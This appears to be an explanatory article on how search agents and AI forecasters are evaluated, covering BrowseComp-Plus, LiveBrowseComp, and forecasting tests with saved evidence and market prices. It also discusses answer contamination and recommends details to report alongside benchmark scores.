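To separate an agent's skill from the search service it uses, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built *BrowseComp-Plus*, a version of BrowseComp in which every agent searches the same saved pages.

To build BrowseComp-Plus, researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the 1,266 BrowseComp questions with their answers and had it look for web pages that supported each clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and adding missing ones, which left 830 questions with complete evidence. To make the search harder, the researchers added pages that look relevant but do not support the answer. They found these by splitting each question into about seven simpler ones and searching Google for each. The finished collection has 100,195 documents.

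The table shows how GPT-4.1 did on the same 830 questions with different kinds of help.

| What GPT-4.1 could use | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Keyword search, showing the start of each document | 14.6% |
| Search by meaning, showing the start of each document | 35.4% |
| Search by meaning, with the option to open whole documents | 43.6% |
| All the supporting documents, with no need to search | 93.5% |

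GPT-4.1 could nearly always answer when given the right documents, so its low scores with search came mostly from failing to find them. Better models' scores also depended on the search program. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with keyword search and 70.1% with search by meaning.

Changing the search program can also change which model scores highest. With keyword search, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.0%, ahead of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which all scored between 14% and 16%. With search by meaning, it scored 28.7% and came last of the five.

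This saved collection is a simplified web, made up of pages that the researchers gathered around the questions. Chen and colleagues tested whether that matters by adding about 9.7 million unrelated documents. The score of the open model Qwen3-32B fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with search by meaning and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with keyword search. They conclude that the larger collection does not change the comparisons, but they tested only two models as complete agents on it, and neither scored above 11%. *CORE* (2026) uses a newer version that pairs the questions with 553 million documents from a web collection built independently of the benchmark.

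### Finding an answer or confirming a guess

A fixed collection does not stop a model from answering from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan et al., 2026) tested how much this matters. It gave six models BrowseComp questions without any tools, then let them search the BrowseComp-Plus collection with every document that supported a correct answer removed. In both tests, a question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right.

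The table also shows the models' scores with live web search on BrowseComp and on LiveBrowseComp, the new test described below. These scores are averages over four attempts, so they are not directly comparable with those in the first two columns.

| Model | No tools (any of four) | Search without supporting pages (any of four) | BrowseComp, live search (average) | LiveBrowseComp, live search (average) |
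|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% | 60.4% | 28.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% | 62.4% | 31.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% | 68.0% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% | 61.4% | 38.3% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% | 59.0% | 28.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% | 60.6% | 30.5% |

MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions without tools, far more than the other five models. Fan and colleagues attribute such closed-book scores to the breadth of what models learn in training, but copies of the test in the training data could have the same effect. Either could explain MiniMax's lead, and closed-book scores alone are not enough to determine which does.

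Every model did much worse with search that could not find the answer than with no search. Fan and colleagues conclude that the agents guess an answer, use search mainly to confirm it, and abandon correct guesses when they find no confirmation. Their search records partly support this. More than half of the queries were based on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and agents used less than a third of the supporting evidence they retrieved. But people also search to check a hunch, so a query based on the model's own reasoning is not by itself a sign of failure.

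The instructions may explain part of the drop. The closed-book prompt instructed models to make their best guess and commit to it. The usual prompt for the search agents required them to investigate rigorously, cross-check credible sources and note uncertainty. An agent that followed this prompt and found no support for its guess had a good reason not to submit it. Withholding the guess counts as a failure on the test, although a user might prefer the caution. Running both conditions with the same instructions would show how much of the drop remains.

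To test search on material that could not be in the models' training data, Fan and colleagues wrote 335 questions that each depend on at least one fact published in the 90 days before they built the test. They drew the facts from databases of news, films, video games, sports results, earthquakes and software flaws, and left out events that had received worldwide attention. Reviewers dropped a question if they could replace all its recent sources with older ones, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.

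The answer to a fresh question may be old. In one sample question, the agent has to identify a software flaw disclosed in 2026, use it to find a similar, earlier flaw in another program, and give the year of that earlier flaw. A model may be able to describe the earlier flaw in detail, but without the 2026 disclosure it cannot identify that flaw as the one the question is about.

Every model scored below 2% without search. With search, the 11 models' average scores ranged from 28.0% for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.2% for GPT-5.4. All of them scored higher on BrowseComp. The paper reports a difference of roughly 25 to 40 points, but the scores in its table differ by 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for ByteDance's Seed 2.0.

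The drop fits the idea that memory had helped on the older test. People with web search solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions don't seem to be harder in general. Copied answers on BrowseComp probably explain little of the gap, since blocking known leaks lowered the scores of Pang and colleagues' agents by at most about 5 points. The search service could explain some of the gap. All the agents used Serper, and obscure new facts may appear on fewer pages, or on pages that the agents' reading tool handles badly.

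LiveBrowseComp will lose this advantage as models are trained on more recent data. One of its sample events is the release of a short film in March 2026, before the stated training cutoff of GPT-6 Astra. The test is also available on Hugging Face, where an agent with open search might find it.

### Separating a forecaster from its evidence

Tao and colleagues make a similar separation for forecasts. They save search results, so they can change either the model or the search service while keeping the other fixed. The table gives each model's Brier score just before the event, both without evidence and with the results saved from Tavily.

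| Forecaster | Closed-book | With saved evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.260 | 0.217 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.300 | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.258 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.279 | 0.244 |
| Market price | – | 0.176 |

Without evidence, all four models did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. All four improved with evidence, although the gains for Claude and DeepSeek could be due to chance. Gemini went from last place to almost level with the best model, so a closed-book test would have been a poor guide to how well it forecasts from news.

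Gemini then forecast the same questions from each service's results. It scored 0.212 with Parallel, 0.213 with Exa, 0.218 with Tavily and 0.255 with Serper. The gap of 0.043 between Parallel and Serper is larger than the gap of 0.027 between the best and worst of the four models when they used Tavily's results. Tao and colleagues conclude that the evidence can matter as much as the model.

Each range depends on one outlier. Without Serper, the services differ by 0.006, and without Claude Sonnet 5, the models differ by 0.003. The result is good evidence that a poor search source can lower a score by more than switching models would raise it, but not that search services generally matter more than models. Serper's disadvantage may also be smaller in practice, when an agent can open the pages behind its short snippets.

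### Copying human forecasts

Many forecasting questions come from prediction markets, where an agent with search can find the current price and repeat it. Paleka and colleagues warn that a claim that models match human forecasters may then be circular. Their example is a market on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and publicly explaining their reasoning since May 2023.

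Even a perfect date limit does not stop an agent from looking up the market price, because the price was public before the outcome. Asking about undecided events does not help either. Paleka and colleagues point out that ForecastBench is vulnerable to this problem because it uses the human crowd's forecast as its standard on unresolved questions, and an agent can match that standard by looking up the forecast.

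A program that repeated the market price without reading any news would have scored 0.176 in the comparison above, better than any of the models. This is why Tao and colleagues hid results that showed the price, which were 6.5% of all the results the services returned.

In a separate test, Gemini could see the market price and trade on it. It seldom copied the price outright, but moved its forecast about halfway towards it. Averaged over all the collection dates, access to other people's beliefs through the price cut Gemini's gap to the market by nearly two thirds, from 0.028 to 0.010.

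Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring a forecaster's edge over the crowd, which one can write as

edge = market's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score

A forecaster that copies the market price has an edge of zero, so the tester can let forecasters see the price, as human traders do. In the table above, GPT-5.6 Terra's edge is 0.176 − 0.217 = −0.041. Tao and colleagues also checked whether the models' forecasts contained information missing from the price. They averaged the four models' forecasts and combined that average with the price, giving the price 80% of the weight. The combination scored 0.179, slightly worse than the price alone, so the models added nothing measurable on these questions.

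### Users have search, so should tests?

One objection to closed-book and fixed-evidence tests is that people use these systems with live search, so a test without it may favour the wrong model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4% of BrowseComp without tools, less than half of MiniMax M2.5's 44.5%. But search added 49.4 points to DeepSeek's score and 28.5 to MiniMax's, which made them nearly equal. Someone choosing a research assistant would learn little from the scores without tools.

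Researchers who prefer fixed collections acknowledge some strengths of live search. Chen and colleagues write that it effectively assesses a complete system, and *CAFE* (2026) describes BrowseComp's live search as realistic but hard to control and reproduce.

Users can search the web, but there is usually no existing answer for them to find. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug normally does so because nobody has fixed it yet. CAISI's definition of solution contamination suggests judging retrieved information by whether it would exist when somebody uses the system for real work.

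| Test question | Real work it stands for | Would exist | Would not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problem | Solving a new programming problem | Manuals, known techniques | The editorial |
| Old software bug | Fixing a bug that is still open | Documentation, earlier code | The later fix |
| Medical exam question | Advising on a new patient | Textbooks, research papers | The question with its answer |
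| Recent fact | Answering a question about the news | The news report | A copy of the test |
| Past event | Forecasting an open event | Earlier news, market prices | The outcome |

The criterion supports giving agents a search tool in all five cases but rules out particular pages. The realism objection therefore justifies providing the tool, but not letting the agent find the editorial. A tester can meet both requirements by running the agent before the answer is public or, failing that, on evidence saved before then.

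The criterion can't be applied until the tester decides which job the test represents. Suppose a company runs an old version of a program and hits a bug that the developers fixed two years ago. A good engineer would look up the fix. Doing so would be a sensible first step in a test of maintaining old software, but it would be contamination in a test of repairing new bugs. NIST makes the general point that a test has to measure what the evaluator intended.

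A tester may also have reason to remove information that passes the criterion. Real forecasters can see market prices, so a test of the whole system should include those prices. Hiding them makes the test less realistic, but it shows how well the model judges the news for itself.

### What to report with the score

Readers need to know how a test was set up to interpret a score on fresh questions. Each detail in the table has either changed a score substantially or changed what the score means.

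| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Training cutoff, date of each question, time of each run | GPT-3's accuracy on *RealTime QA* dropped when the search ran more than about a day after the quiz |
| Search service, date limits, blocked sites, and whether the agent could open pages | GPT-4.1 scored anywhere from 14.6% to 43.6% on the same collection |
| Closed-book score on the same questions | MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% on a browsing test without browsing |
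| Number of attempts and how they count | MiniMax M2.5 with search scored 60.4% on average and 73.0% if any of four attempts counted |
| Whether the agent could see human forecasts | Gemini's gap to the market was 0.028 with prices hidden and 0.010 with prices shown |
| How the tester looked for copied answers and treated those runs | Dreadnode's runs without an instruction scored 26.1%, 38.9% or 41.5%, depending on the rule |

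Secondhand reports of a result sometimes leave out these details. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp from memory, but omits that the model had four attempts at each question. A reader who subtracts this figure from the average score with search would put the benefit of search at 16 points, but it is 28.5 points when both scores are counted the same way.

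The closed-book run should use the same instructions as the run with search, except those about the tools. If the model is told to guess in one run and to be careful in the other, the difference between the scores also includes the effect of those instructions. For forecasts, Tao and colleagues recommend reporting the market price and a margin of error beside each model's score.

A report can cover most of this in a few sentences, as in this invented example: "The agent attempted each of 400 problems once in September 2026, while the contests were still running. Its stated training cutoff was June 2026. It could search Google and open any page. It solved 41% of the problems, compared with 35% under the same instructions without search. Two people read every log and found no run that had opened a solution." A reader can tell from this that search probably helped by about 6 percentage points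 and that the help was legitimate. Without the run dates and the log findings, the reader couldn't tell whether the gain came from editorials instead.
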